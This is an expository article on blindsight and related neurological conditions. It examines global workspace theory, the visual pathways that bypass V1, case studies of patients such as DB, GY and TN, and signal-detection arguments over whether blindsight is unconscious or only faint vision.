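# Blindsight, visual form agnosia and neglect: information that guides behaviour but cannot be reported

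## The global workspace, and how information can fail to reach it

Some people with brain damage respond accurately to things they say they cannot see or recognise. One of them, patient DF, could turn a card so that it slid through a slot whose angle she could not report. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can point at things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. People with neglect fail to notice what lies on one side of them, yet words and pictures on that side can still affect their answers. Some people who cannot identify a familiar face still show a bodily response to it.

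Global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness in psychology and neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when a shared channel makes it available to many of the brain's systems at once. Information about the slot's angle clearly reached DF's hand. It may have entered the shared channel but reached only some of the systems that usually receive information from it, or it may have passed from eye to hand without entering the channel. It is also possible that she could have reported the angle but for some reason did not.

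### From Baars to the neuronal workspace

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the psychologist Bernard Baars (1988) described the mind as a society of specialised processors, most of which work unconsciously and in parallel. They handle routine tasks among themselves. A new problem that needs several processors has to go through the global workspace, a working memory of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to the whole system. No central executive decides which processors should receive which information. Baars compares this to a town with a television station. Neighbours deal with each other without it, but in an emergency the station can broadcast a call for volunteers, and residents decide for themselves whether to respond.

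"Global" here means only that many different subsystems can use the information. A *consumer* is any system that can take up a piece of information and act on it. Reaching, memory, speech and priming (the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one) are all consumers. *Broadcast* is the distribution of the workspace's content to its consumers. Even a healthy broadcast does not affect all of them. *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), a University at Buffalo course page, reproduces a passage in which the message goes to all other processors "that can understand" it. A reflex that steadies the legs, for example, cannot use a line of verse. Judging whether a broadcast is incomplete therefore requires comparing the consumers it reaches with those the same content normally reaches.

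The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later proposed how the brain implements the workspace. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes it as a set of neurons with long-distance connections, which are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, at the front of the brain. These neurons link the systems for perception, preparing movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

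Information enters the workspace through a loop in which neurons in a perceptual area excite workspace neurons, which send signals back and amplify the original activity. This loop takes time to establish, and Dehaene and Naccache estimate that it needs at least about 100 milliseconds of stable amplification. They illustrated this with a small simulated network, a chain of processors in which one was also connected to a distant workspace. A short burst of input travelled down the whole chain and died away, while a slightly longer burst triggered activity that sustained itself.

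This sudden, self-sustaining spread is called *ignition*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a workspace-like structure inside Anthropic's language model Claude, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that ignition in the human brain is all-or-none and occurs roughly 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold of visibility, the brain's responses fall into two clusters, one large and one small. People's reports follow a similar pattern. According to *Book Summary*, an online digest of Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, nobody sees a word flashed for about 40 milliseconds between two masking patterns. At about 50 milliseconds, people see it roughly half the time, and they report either the whole word or nothing.

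The workspace has limited capacity because one ignited content keeps others out. When people look for letters in a rapid stream of symbols, the first letter can make them miss a second one that comes soon after. This is called the attentional blink.

In the neuronal version of the theory, neurons join and leave the workspace from moment to moment, and Dehaene and Naccache do not identify it with any fixed set of areas. Activity in one region therefore cannot show whether a slot's angle entered the workspace. Researchers have to look at how activity spreads and at what the person can do with the information.

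### Why report became the test

Speech is one of the processes that use information in the workspace. If all of that information is available to speech, people should be able to say what is in the workspace, so Dehaene and Naccache treat what people say about their experience as primary data. They don't treat it as infallible, since people do misdescribe the causes of their own behaviour. A report can also be a key press or a rating on a visibility scale. *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness* (White, 2026) cites an informal survey in which cognitive psychologists ranked verbal report first among behavioural signs of conscious experience.

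White is not persuaded by the ranking. In his view, information needs only a route to the mechanism that produces speech to be reportable. A broadcast would provide one, but so would a dedicated connection from a single visual area to the speech system. If he is right, a report does not prove that the information reached any other system, and a missing report shows only that the information did not reach the speech system.

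Workspace theorists can reply that reportable information brings other abilities with it. Dehaene and Naccache tentatively name three such abilities, which are holding the information across a delay, combining operations in a new way, and starting an action on purpose. For the second, they cite an experiment in which people classified a string of characters as red or green just after the word RED or GREEN had appeared. Normally people answer faster when the word matches the colour. The experimenters made the two clash on three trials out of four, so the word usually predicted the opposite colour. People who could see the word learned to use this and became faster on the clashing trials. When a mask hid the word, it still affected people, who remained faster when it matched the colour, but they could not use it strategically.

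In healthy people, whether someone can report information is a reasonable guide to whether it has been broadcast. Report is much less reliable after brain damage, which might cut speech off from information that other brain systems still receive.

The philosopher Ned Block separates two senses of "conscious". *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* summarises access consciousness as the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the look of red. Workspace theory is mainly a theory of access. Block, like *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, calls the systems that receive accessible information "consuming" systems, hence the term "consumer". Block holds that people experience more than they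 can access. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that anything will be left to explain once science fully explains access.

### What keeps information out

Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, classified non-conscious information by the thing that stops it from entering the workspace.

*Subliminal* information is too weak to trigger ignition. The standard example is a word flashed for 40 milliseconds. An unseen "radio" still speeds the response to a visible "RADIO" moments later, but the effect fades in well under a second. Attention can strengthen the processing of such a word without bringing it to the threshold for ignition.

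*Preconscious* information is strong enough to enter the workspace but stays out because attention is elsewhere. A spectator counting passes in a ball game, for example, can fail to see someone in a gorilla costume walk through the players. The brain's early response to such information can still be large. When Dehaene and colleagues recorded brain activity during the attentional blink, missed and seen words produced nearly the same signal for about the first 180 milliseconds, although people gave the missed words the lowest possible visibility rating. The information can stay in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds and may still enter the workspace if it becomes free. This category is the most disputed. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture in the 2025–26 course at the Collège de France, Dehaene acknowledges that Block and the neuroscientist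 Victor Lamme regard it as experience without access.

Other information is *disconnected*. Neurons represent it explicitly, but they lack the two-way links with workspace neurons that a loop requires. For example, introspection cannot reach the information in the circuits that regulate breathing and posture. Injury can also disconnect information by severing the fibres between brain regions. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the dorsal stream, the visual pathway from occipital to parietal cortex that helps to guide the hand, may also be permanently inaccessible to consciousness. If so, the theory can explain how DF could turn a card to fit a slot without being able to report the slot's angle.

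Information can also be present in a *diffuse code*. An observer who recorded every neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, could in principle work out that a face was present. But no small group of those neurons fires specifically for faces, so workspace neurons have nothing definite to amplify. Later areas have to extract the face first, and if they are damaged, the person will not see one, even if the primary visual cortex is working well.

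Dehaene and colleagues add one more category, latent knowledge, which exists only in the strength of connections between neurons. In *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, Dehaene (2009) gives the example of grammatical competence, where a speaker hears at once that a sentence is wrong but often cannot state the rule.

A stronger or longer stimulus can bring subliminal information into the workspace, and a shift of attention can do the same for preconscious information. Neither should help if the connections are missing or the code is diffuse. All these categories describe information that fails to enter the workspace, so the classification omits information that enters but then reaches only some of the systems that could use it.

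### Partial broadcast, separate route, or a withheld report

In *partial broadcast*, information enters the shared channel but reaches only some of the consumers it normally reaches. For example, someone who has lost her speech after a stroke might still be able to draw what she saw, remember it the next day and plan around it. A *separate route* takes information to one or a few consumers without passing through the shared channel, as when the pupil narrows in bright light.

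The third possibility is that the information is available for report but the person does not report it. She may have a faint impression and set a high criterion for calling it "seeing", or she may take the question to be about normal vision. In either case, the lack of a report is weak evidence about how her brain distributes information.

Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| What researchers can examine | Partial broadcast | Separate route | Withheld report |
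|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Several unrelated consumers have the information | One consumer, or a few closely related ones | All the usual consumers, speech included |
| A delay before the response | The information survives | It fades, unless the route has a store of its own | The information survives |
| A new strategy built on the information | Possible through the consumers that still receive it | Not possible | Possible |
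| Brain activity | Ignition | Activity in the route, without ignition | Ignition, or weaker activity if the impression is faint |
| A change in the question or in the cost of a wrong answer | Little effect on report | Little effect on report | Report changes |

Workspace theory allows a person to follow an instruction to press one key for a square and another for a circle, even when she says she cannot see the shapes and information about them never enters the workspace. Her responses look flexible, but Dehaene and Naccache argue that a conscious instruction can set up a new pathway in advance, which an unseen stimulus can then activate. In 2001 they predicted that an unseen stimulus could not itself select the task from one trial to the next. Dehaene now calls that prediction "more controversial", because experiments have found that unseen stimuli can influence task-switching and the stopping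 of a response. He considers the effects minuscule and attributes them to failed ignition, a brief flicker of workspace activity that does not sustain itself. A small effect of this kind is therefore weak evidence for partial broadcast, though a large and lasting one would be much harder to explain as failed ignition.

The neuronal theory leaves little room for partial broadcast, because it holds that a stimulus that occupies the workspace long enough to alter top-down control should always be globally reportable. Damage could still break the link between the workspace and speech, but that should prevent reports of every kind of content. DF could not report the shape and orientation of objects, but she could talk about a great deal else. To explain such a selective loss, partial broadcast needs a fault specific to one kind of content and one kind of consumer. Baars's looser wording permits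 that, since speech might be unable to "understand" a message that the reaching system can use. A separate route from eye to hand needs no such fault, but we would still have to explain why the angle failed to reach speech by the ordinary path.

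## Blindsight: what people can do with stimuli they say they do not see

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) to respond accurately to things they say they cannot see. V1 lies at the back of the brain and receives most of the signals the eyes send to the cortex. Each hemisphere's V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field. A stroke, injury or operation that destroys the left V1 therefore leaves a person blind to everything to the right of where they are looking, whichever eye they use. Doctors call this hemianopia. The eyes still work, and many patients keep a small area of sight around the centre of gaze, because the damage often spares the part of V1 that serves it.

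Doctors map the blind area with perimetry. The patient looks steadily at a central point while spots of light appear at different positions, and presses a button on seeing one. Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, mapped the visual field of a patient known as DB and found him blind across the whole left half. In some places he did not respond even to the brightest light the machine could show. This kind of map records only what the patient reports. Researchers discovered blindsight when they asked patients to look at the light, point to it or guess what it was, instead of asking whether they saw it.

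### Eye movements and pointing

During the First World War, the neurologist George Riddoch examined soldiers with bullet wounds to V1 and found that some could see moving or flickering things in an otherwise blind part of the visual field. Later experiments showed that monkeys could still detect visual stimuli and tell them apart after surgeons had removed V1 on both sides. Foley and Kentridge write in *Type-2 Blindsight* that researchers assumed any such leftover vision was conscious. Experimenters had tested what monkeys could do but relied on what people said. Since most human patients said they were blind, V1 seemed to matter more to people than to monkeys.

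Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost (1973) gave patients a test more like the monkeys', telling them to move their eyes towards a light in the blind field. The patients said they were not aware of any light and were responding by chance, but *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* reports that they could direct their eyes towards it. In Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder describes the effect as a "slight tendency" to look towards the stimuli.

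A patient might find a light by moving their eyes until it falls on the sighted part of the field. Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, describes a later experiment that prevented this. Lights appeared at five positions in a man's blind field for a tenth of a second, so each had gone before his eyes began to move. A sound signalled when to guess. The places he looked at still corresponded clearly to the lights' positions.

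DB was the first patient researchers tested at length. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformation of blood vessels from the back of his right hemisphere, along with much of V1 on that side. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues published their first experiments with him the following year. In *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, Overgaard and Mogensen (2014) report that DB's eye movements corresponded only weakly to the position of a light, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one at well above chance, and he did better with larger figures. Scientific American reports that DB was astonished because he had thought his guesses were random.

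Sceptics suggested that patients were detecting light that scattered inside the eye and reached the sighted part of the field. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes a control for this that uses the optic disc, the natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could detect a light that fell entirely on the disc only if it scattered to other parts of the retina. They did not detect it, though they reliably detected the same light in the blind field around the disc.

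DB's blindsight lasted for decades. When he was in his sixties, Trevethan and colleagues showed him a small, faint pattern of stripes in one of two time intervals, and he pressed a button to say which. He was right 87% of the time in his blind field and 50% of the time, which is chance, in his sighted field. When the experimenters mixed blind-field and sighted-field trials, he scored 84% and 56% respectively. Six people of about his age with normal vision averaged 57%, so DB detected at least this pattern better in his blind field than they did with normal sight.

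### GY and TN

Patient GY lost most of his left V1 in a road accident when he was eight. Weiskrantz found that he could follow a moving target with his hand, copying straight and curved paths anywhere in the blind half of his visual field. In another experiment, a small spot moved in one of two directions. GY pressed one of two keys to report its direction, guessing if necessary, and one of two "commentary keys" to report whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. As the spot's contrast fell, he reported awareness on far fewer trials but kept choosing the right direction. When the spot moved at about 15 degrees of visual angle per second or slower (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length), he reported no awareness but still judged its direction well.

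A patient may fail one test of blindsight and pass another in which the stimulus is only slightly different. Under conditions that suit normal vision, GY was at chance in detecting a soft-edged patch of light, but he detected it almost every time when it came on and off slightly more abruptly.

In 1996 Weiskrantz wrote that only a minority of patients with V1 damage had shown blindsight. Some of the failures may be due to unsuitable stimuli, or to long, tiring sessions of guessing about things the patients cannot see. He thought the most important reason was that human injuries almost always extend beyond V1 and can destroy the areas that would otherwise receive the information. De Gelder now says many more patients have blindsight than scientists once realised.

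DB and GY could each see half of the visual field normally, but a patient known as TN could see nothing. He had two strokes at the age of 52, and *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that they destroyed his left and right visual cortices 36 days apart. According to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, he could not report any of the small lights that experimenters flashed at 64 positions on a screen.

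Researchers discovered TN's abilities by accident. One of them smiled while examining him, and he appeared to smile back. Three years later, according to The Psychologist, someone was guiding him down a corridor when he moved, apparently to avoid a collision. De Gelder and her colleagues then tested him for *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008). They placed barriers along a long corridor and filmed him walking down it. He had neither his cane nor a guide, according to CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly*. He went round every obstacle without touching any. Afterwards he insisted that he had simply walked along the hallway, and he could not explain or describe how he had moved. One man's walk cannot be scored against chance as hundreds of guesses can, but it shows a skill he could use without an experimenter giving him options to choose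 between.

TN's walking resembles that of Helen, a monkey whose V1 Weiskrantz had removed. Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that she seemed completely blind until he began to play with her and offer her food. Within the first week, she would reach for a small light when it flashed. After seven years, she could run around an arena without hitting obstacles and find peanuts on the ground.

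### The routes around V1

Surviving pieces of V1 may explain blindsight in some patients, but they cannot explain it in all of them. Robert Fendrich and colleagues found a man who could detect stimuli without awareness in an island of his blind field one degree across, but nowhere around it. Some researchers concluded that blindsight always depends on surviving V1. However, GY can follow movement across his whole blind field, which would require a great many islands, and a search with the same method found none. A brain scan also showed no activity in V1 while he watched moving stimuli. Monkeys keep some vision even after complete removal of V1.

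The other possibility is a route that bypasses V1. The retina sends signals to about ten brain structures. The connections that do not lead to V1 are a minority, but Weiskrantz notes that they contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

One candidate route begins at the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. From there, signals can pass to the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, and on to visual areas of the cortex beyond V1. De Gelder describes a test of this route using colour. A patient pressed a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side, while a second square sometimes appeared on his blind side. A grey square on the blind side made him respond faster and his pupils shrink. A purple square had neither effect. The experimenters had chosen a purple that only one type of cone in the retina detects, and the colliculus gets no signals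 from that type. Brain scans showed that the colliculus was most active when the unseen square was grey.

Experiments on monkeys support the same conclusion. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, removing the colliculus or blocking its connection to the pulvinar impairs the vision that remains after V1 damage. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (2026) complicates this account. When the experimenters temporarily switched off V1 in monkeys, they found no evidence that signals from the retina alone could make neurons in the colliculus respond to a stimulus. These neurons do respond in monkeys with long-standing V1 damage. The paper suggests that the route from the retina may be too weak to drive them in a healthy brain and may grow stronger over weeks or months after an injury.

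If that is right, blindsight may depend partly on connections that the injury has changed. In *The nature of blindsight*, Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) instead take the view that it mostly reveals pathways that work without awareness in everybody. How soon an animal recovers is relevant to this disagreement. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* (2026) found that monkeys had some ability to make eye movements early after the damage. A timing cue mainly increased their atypical eye movements and did less to improve accurate ones. The paper attributes the atypical movements largely to the colliculus and suggests that the more accurate ones depend on pathways that carry finer spatial detail.

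One such pathway runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to V1. Some of its neurons connect directly to V5 (also called MT), a cortical area specialised for motion. Zeki (2015) reports in *Area V5* that signals take about 30 milliseconds to reach V5 by the route that bypasses V1 and about 60 milliseconds through V1. GY's V5 was active when stimuli moved in his blind field.

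Scans that trace nerve fibres support this route in people. Derrien and colleagues cite a study of 17 patients with V1 damage in which everyone who had blindsight also had an intact connection between the geniculate nucleus and V5. *Subcortical pathways to extrastriate visual cortex underlie residual vision following bilateral damage* reports that, among patients blind on one side, only those with blindsight have a connection resembling that of healthy people. These findings are correlations, and a larger injury could damage both the connection and something else that blindsight needs. In a more direct test, experimenters temporarily silenced the geniculate nucleus in monkeys without V1, and the animals could no longer detect stimuli in the blind field.

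The two routes may not be separate. *Morphological and Molecular Distinctions of Parallel Processing Streams Reveal Two Koniocellular Pathways* (2025) found that in tree shrews the colliculus has a prominent connection to one class of geniculate neurons. In monkeys, many neurons of this class survive the loss of V1 and connect to other visual areas. The colliculus can therefore reach the cortex through the geniculate nucleus as well as the pulvinar, so silencing the geniculate nucleus may also block signals from the colliculus. This would explain why damage to either structure impairs blindsight.

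Different blindsight abilities may also depend on different brain pathways. Derrien and colleagues describe a proposal that pointing and eye movements rely on the colliculus and the dorsal stream, while guesses about what a stimulus is rely on the geniculate nucleus and the ventral stream, which runs from occipital to temporal cortex and helps people recognise objects. In one study, GY's dorsal areas were active during visually guided actions, but his ventral areas were not.

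### Which systems receive the information

Information from the blind field reaches the systems that move the eyes, the hand and the legs, although no single patient has shown every ability equally well. It also reaches systems involved in emotion. GY could guess the expression on a face he said he could not see, but not whose face it was. In a later experiment, de Gelder's team put electrodes over the muscles that GY and DB used to smile and frown, and showed them happy and fearful faces and bodies. Their muscles also reacted to images on the blind side, and faster than to images the patients could see. The bodies had blurred faces, so the patients were not simply copying an expression.

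A possible pathway for these reactions runs from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala, which is important in processing emotion. Scans have traced fibres along this pathway in people, and *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys* (2026) describes its final connection in macaques. The anatomy shows that a signal could take this path, but not that GY's or DB's reactions depended on it.

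Unseen stimuli can also affect attention. Overgaard and Mogensen describe an experiment in which cues in GY's blind field directed his attention, even to places in the half of the visual field that he could see.

Patients rarely use the information on their own initiative. Overgaard and Mogensen note that patients usually need a prompt to respond to it, and appear completely blind in everyday life and standard clinical tests. TN still walks with a stick and needs a guide. De Gelder thinks this is partly because he regards himself as blind, and that he will depend on the stick until he is convinced that he can see without knowing it. This belief may help explain why he does not try to use the ability he showed in the corridor, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because he also failed to report the lights on the screen. He can still react without a prompt, as he did when he smiled and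 when he moved to avoid the collision.

GY also had trouble using the information in a new way. Derrien and colleagues describe a task in which he had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" when an arrow pointed left. He could do the ordinary version without awareness, but he performed at chance on the reversed one.

### Type 1 and type 2 blindsight

In type 1 blindsight, the person responds accurately and reports no experience of the stimulus. In type 2, they report some awareness of it but often deny that they see it. DB said the experience was like "a finger is pointing through the screen". GY compared his experience of movement to having his eyes shut against the sun and being able to tell which way a hand is waving in front of him. Other patients have described dark shadows, pinpricks or a black shadow on a black background.

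Foley and Kentridge argue that most people with blindsight show both types, depending on the stimulus, and that it is therefore a mistake to sort patients into one or the other, as writers often do. Fast movement, strong contrast and abrupt changes make awareness more likely. Awareness can also depend on how a test is arranged. In Trevethan and colleagues' experiment, DB reported awareness of the faint stripes on 80% of trials when they appeared only in his blind field. When trials in the blind and sighted fields were mixed, he reported no awareness of the stripes in his blind field, yet his accuracy hardly changed.

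The amount of awareness also varies between people. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) reports on eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage, two of whom said they perceived more than 90% of the targets in their blind field. Derrien and colleagues describe another group who could sense that something had appeared but performed at chance when they had to choose between answers. They call this "blindsense" and acknowledge that it is disputed. Researchers also disagree about whether type 1 blindsight occurs without experience or whether the patients have faint conscious vision that they do not report.

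### When a guess is also a report

Many of the responses that demonstrate blindsight are words or key presses. GY could name colours in his blind field while reporting no experience of colour. Werth describes a patient, HU, who said he could see nothing in his blind field and had to guess whether a light was present. He was right on 99% of 290 trials. When HU correctly guessed that a light was there, he conveyed the same fact as the report "there is a light", but he did not say he had seen it.

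*What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* argues that when GY indicates which way a spot moved, he is already making a conscious statement about it. On this view, he uses the commentary keys to report something further, whether he would call the experience seeing. Whether or not that argument is right, information about the stimulus must reach the systems that produce speech and choose between keys, which a route serving only eye movements or reaching could not explain.

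A guess and a confident report may still get their information in different ways. If an instruction can set up the kind of pathway Dehaene and Naccache propose, an unseen stimulus could trigger the right word or key without entering the workspace. This could also explain why patients need to be told to guess. But if an instruction can connect a leftward arrow to the answer "left", it is not obvious why another could not connect it to "right", a task GY failed. He may have been unable to suppress the more natural answer. His failure is also hard to explain by partial broadcast, because information that had entered the workspace should have been available for the new rule.

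## Whether blindsight is unconscious or only faint vision

People with blindsight may consciously see more than they report. In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that the evidence for blindsight showed only poor conscious vision in people who had to be very sure they had seen something before they would say "yes". Psychologists had already made the same objection to experiments in which healthy people complained that they could not see a dim or distant figure, then guessed what it was well above chance. The objection comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence.

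### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose someone watches a screen and says after each trial whether a faint spot appeared. Activity in her visual system varies even when the screen is blank, and signal detection theory represents this variation as a bell curve. A spot adds to the activity, so the trials with a spot form a second bell curve, which is centred on a higher level of activity and overlaps the first. She says "yes" when the activity exceeds a certain level, her *criterion*. Her *sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

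Experimenters calculate both from her hits (the proportion of spots to which she says "yes") and her false alarms (the proportion of blank trials on which she says "yes"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes about −0.52 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The criterion, c, is zero for someone who has no bias toward "yes" or "no" and positive for someone reluctant to say "yes".

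With 30% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is about 1.12 and c about 1.08. This observer denies seeing the spot on 70% of the trials in which it appears. If the spot instead always appears in one of two time intervals and she has to say which, she no longer has to decide whether there was enough activity to count as a spot. She can choose the interval with more activity. The difference in activity between the two intervals averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2 because the activity in both intervals varies. She therefore chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.12, she is correct about 79% of the time.

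A single faint signal and a strict criterion can therefore produce frequent denials and good guesses. If the same signal is behind both kinds of answer, then according to the theory, the d′ from the yes/no task should predict the forced-choice score. A score well above that prediction would mean that a strict criterion is not the whole explanation.

### GY's yes/no answers and his guesses

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey ran this test on GY, using static patterns in his blind field. In 1997 they found that he was more sensitive when he chose between two intervals than his yes/no answers predicted. The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau note in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021) that the prediction held in his sighted field.

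Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, describe the follow-up experiments Azzopardi and Cowey ran with GY in 1998. GY looked for static black and white stripes at four levels of contrast, and he was more sensitive in forced choice at every level. He also looked for moving bars and clusters of dots. His sensitivity to these agreed in the two tasks, and Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that his blindsight for movement reflected only a difference in criterion.

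GY's criterion was strict when he answered yes or no. The philosopher Ian Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that c was 1.867 in that task and close to zero in forced choice. By the formulas above, someone with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.867 would report only about 9% of the stimuli but would choose the right interval 76% of the time.

Brogaard and Gatzia argue that forced choice rules out response bias as an explanation of blindsight. It does rule out bias as an explanation of patients' success at guessing, but the faint-vision account uses bias to explain their denials of seeing, which come from yes/no questions.

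The result with static patterns is harder for that account to explain, because it suggests that GY's guesses drew on information that his yes/no answers could not use. Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed that his criterion might have been unstable. If a criterion shifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, the yes/no task underestimates d′ by a factor of √(1 + s²). An observer with a true d′ of 1.12 whose criterion varied as much as the sensory noise would appear to have a d′ of 0.79. Forced choice, which doesn't need that criterion, would still give 1.12. In some conditions, GY's answers also depended on his previous answers in the way this explanation predicts.

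Phillips accepts this explanation. He suggests that the problem arose only with static patterns because people learn from experience where to set a criterion, and GY makes little use of static things in his blind field in everyday life. Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence he uses moving things there either. In their view, his criterion was unstable because he had no conscious experience of static patterns to base it on. An unstable criterion could therefore be a result of unconscious vision, not only an alternative explanation for GY's results.

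Similar tests on healthy people favour response bias as the explanation. In *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013) used magnetic pulses to disrupt volunteers' visual cortex a tenth of a second after a slanted bar appeared. The volunteers' answers resembled blindsight, but their sensitivity was the same in the yes/no and forced-choice tasks. Apparent blindsight produced this way may therefore reflect caution about reporting the bar. GY's results with static patterns are different, which is why so much of the argument is about him.

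### What faint vision would predict

Phillips holds that blindsight is conscious vision, but very weak and different in kind from normal sight. If he is right, patients should report more when asked whether they are aware of something than when asked whether they see it. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white light at many points in GY's blind field. When asked to press a button if he *saw* something, he hardly responded except near the centre of gaze, where some of his V1 survives. When asked to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz had found the same with another patient, EY, whose blind area almost vanished when the question was about awareness.

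Phillips also predicts that awareness and accuracy will rise and fall together as long as the criterion stays the same. Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche tested GY's judgements of movement in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported some awareness and performed better. In a smaller group of blocks he reported no awareness but scored well above chance. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that he had become bored and stopped reporting faint impressions. Michel and Lau object to treating cases like these as stray results, because true blindsight is rare and a theory of it has to explain the exceptions.

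Other experiments suggest that the patients may have relied on very little visual information. GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but he lost the ability when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly or let it appear while his eyes were closed. With red and blue, his score fell from 92% to 48% when he opened his eyes only after the colour had appeared. He was apparently using the sudden change and not the colour itself. DB could tell an X from an O, but this does not show that he could see shapes. He could not tell figures apart when they contained lines at the same angles, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

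Phillips suggests that these patients experience part of the blind field as standing out, without seeing an object, a shape or a colour there. A patient could then honestly answer "no" when asked whether he sees anything. Healthy people also set strict criteria for saying they see something near the limits of vision, though GY's criterion was extreme. Phillips adds that GY had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and may have been sensitive to what experimenters expected of a famous blindsight patient.

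Michel and Lau think this kind of experience is too vague to explain the patients' accuracy. A person can know that something happened on the right without knowing whether it moved up or down. A vague feeling might sometimes be enough. GY said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, and he could use that difference to choose between the two colours. It is harder to see how a difference in strength could help him judge the direction of movement.

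For movement, though, GY's experience may have been more specific. Stoerig and Barth found a moving texture that, shown in his sighted field, matched his experience of a bar moving in his blind field. He judged the direction of each about equally well. They could not find a match for static patterns. As soon as a static pattern in the sighted field was strong enough for him to see, he said it was "visual" and therefore nothing like what he was aware of in his blind field.

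### Graded scales of awareness

A yes/no question may miss weak experiences because it allows only two answers. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: no experience, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Its designers based the levels on how healthy people chose to describe briefly flashed figures.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, used it with GR, a 31-year-old woman who could not see in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They first showed her a triangle, circle or square on 33 trials at 11 places in the blind area, and asked whether she had seen it and which shape it was. She correctly identified 6 of the 7 shapes she said she had seen, and 12 of the 26 she said she had not. Overgaard and colleagues count this as blindsight, but the evidence is weak, because someone guessing at random among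 three shapes would get about 9 of the 26 right on average, and 12 or more roughly one time in eight.

They then repeated the task with the four-level scale. The clearer GR said her experience was, the more often she was right, in the blind area as well as the sighted one. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seeing, her ratings almost matched her earlier yes/no answers. They concluded that she had been setting her threshold for "seen" too high.

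Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, pointed out that GR's "unseen" figures might have been the ones shown most briefly or in the worst places. They ran a larger study with SL, a woman whose left V1 was completely destroyed. Every stimulus appeared in the same place for 72 milliseconds. She judged one feature at a time, over 320 trials each. In the first experiment she said whether she had seen the feature or guessed it. In the second she used the four-level scale, and the researchers added blank trials and a set of stimuli that were very hard to tell apart. The table gives her accuracy with the original stimuli, where chance is 50%.

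| Feature | First experiment: "guessed" | Second experiment: no experience | Second experiment: brief glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Colour | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Contrast | 61% | Too few trials | 66% |
| Direction of moving stripes | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Direction of a moving bar | 55% | 47% | 51% |

In the first experiment, SL's guesses were reliably above chance for everything except the moving stripes. In the second, she was above chance only for contrast, and only when she reported some experience. She scored 77% for contrast when she called the experience almost clear. Averaged over the five features, she reported awareness on 11% of trials in the first experiment and 65% in the second. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision.

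Phillips cites the study in his favour, but it supports him only in part. SL's much higher rate of reported awareness shows how strongly the response options affect what a patient reports, and the contrast results fit his account well. For orientation, colour and the moving bar, however, SL did not repeat her earlier success in the second experiment, so it cannot show whether her guesses in the first had depended on a faint experience.

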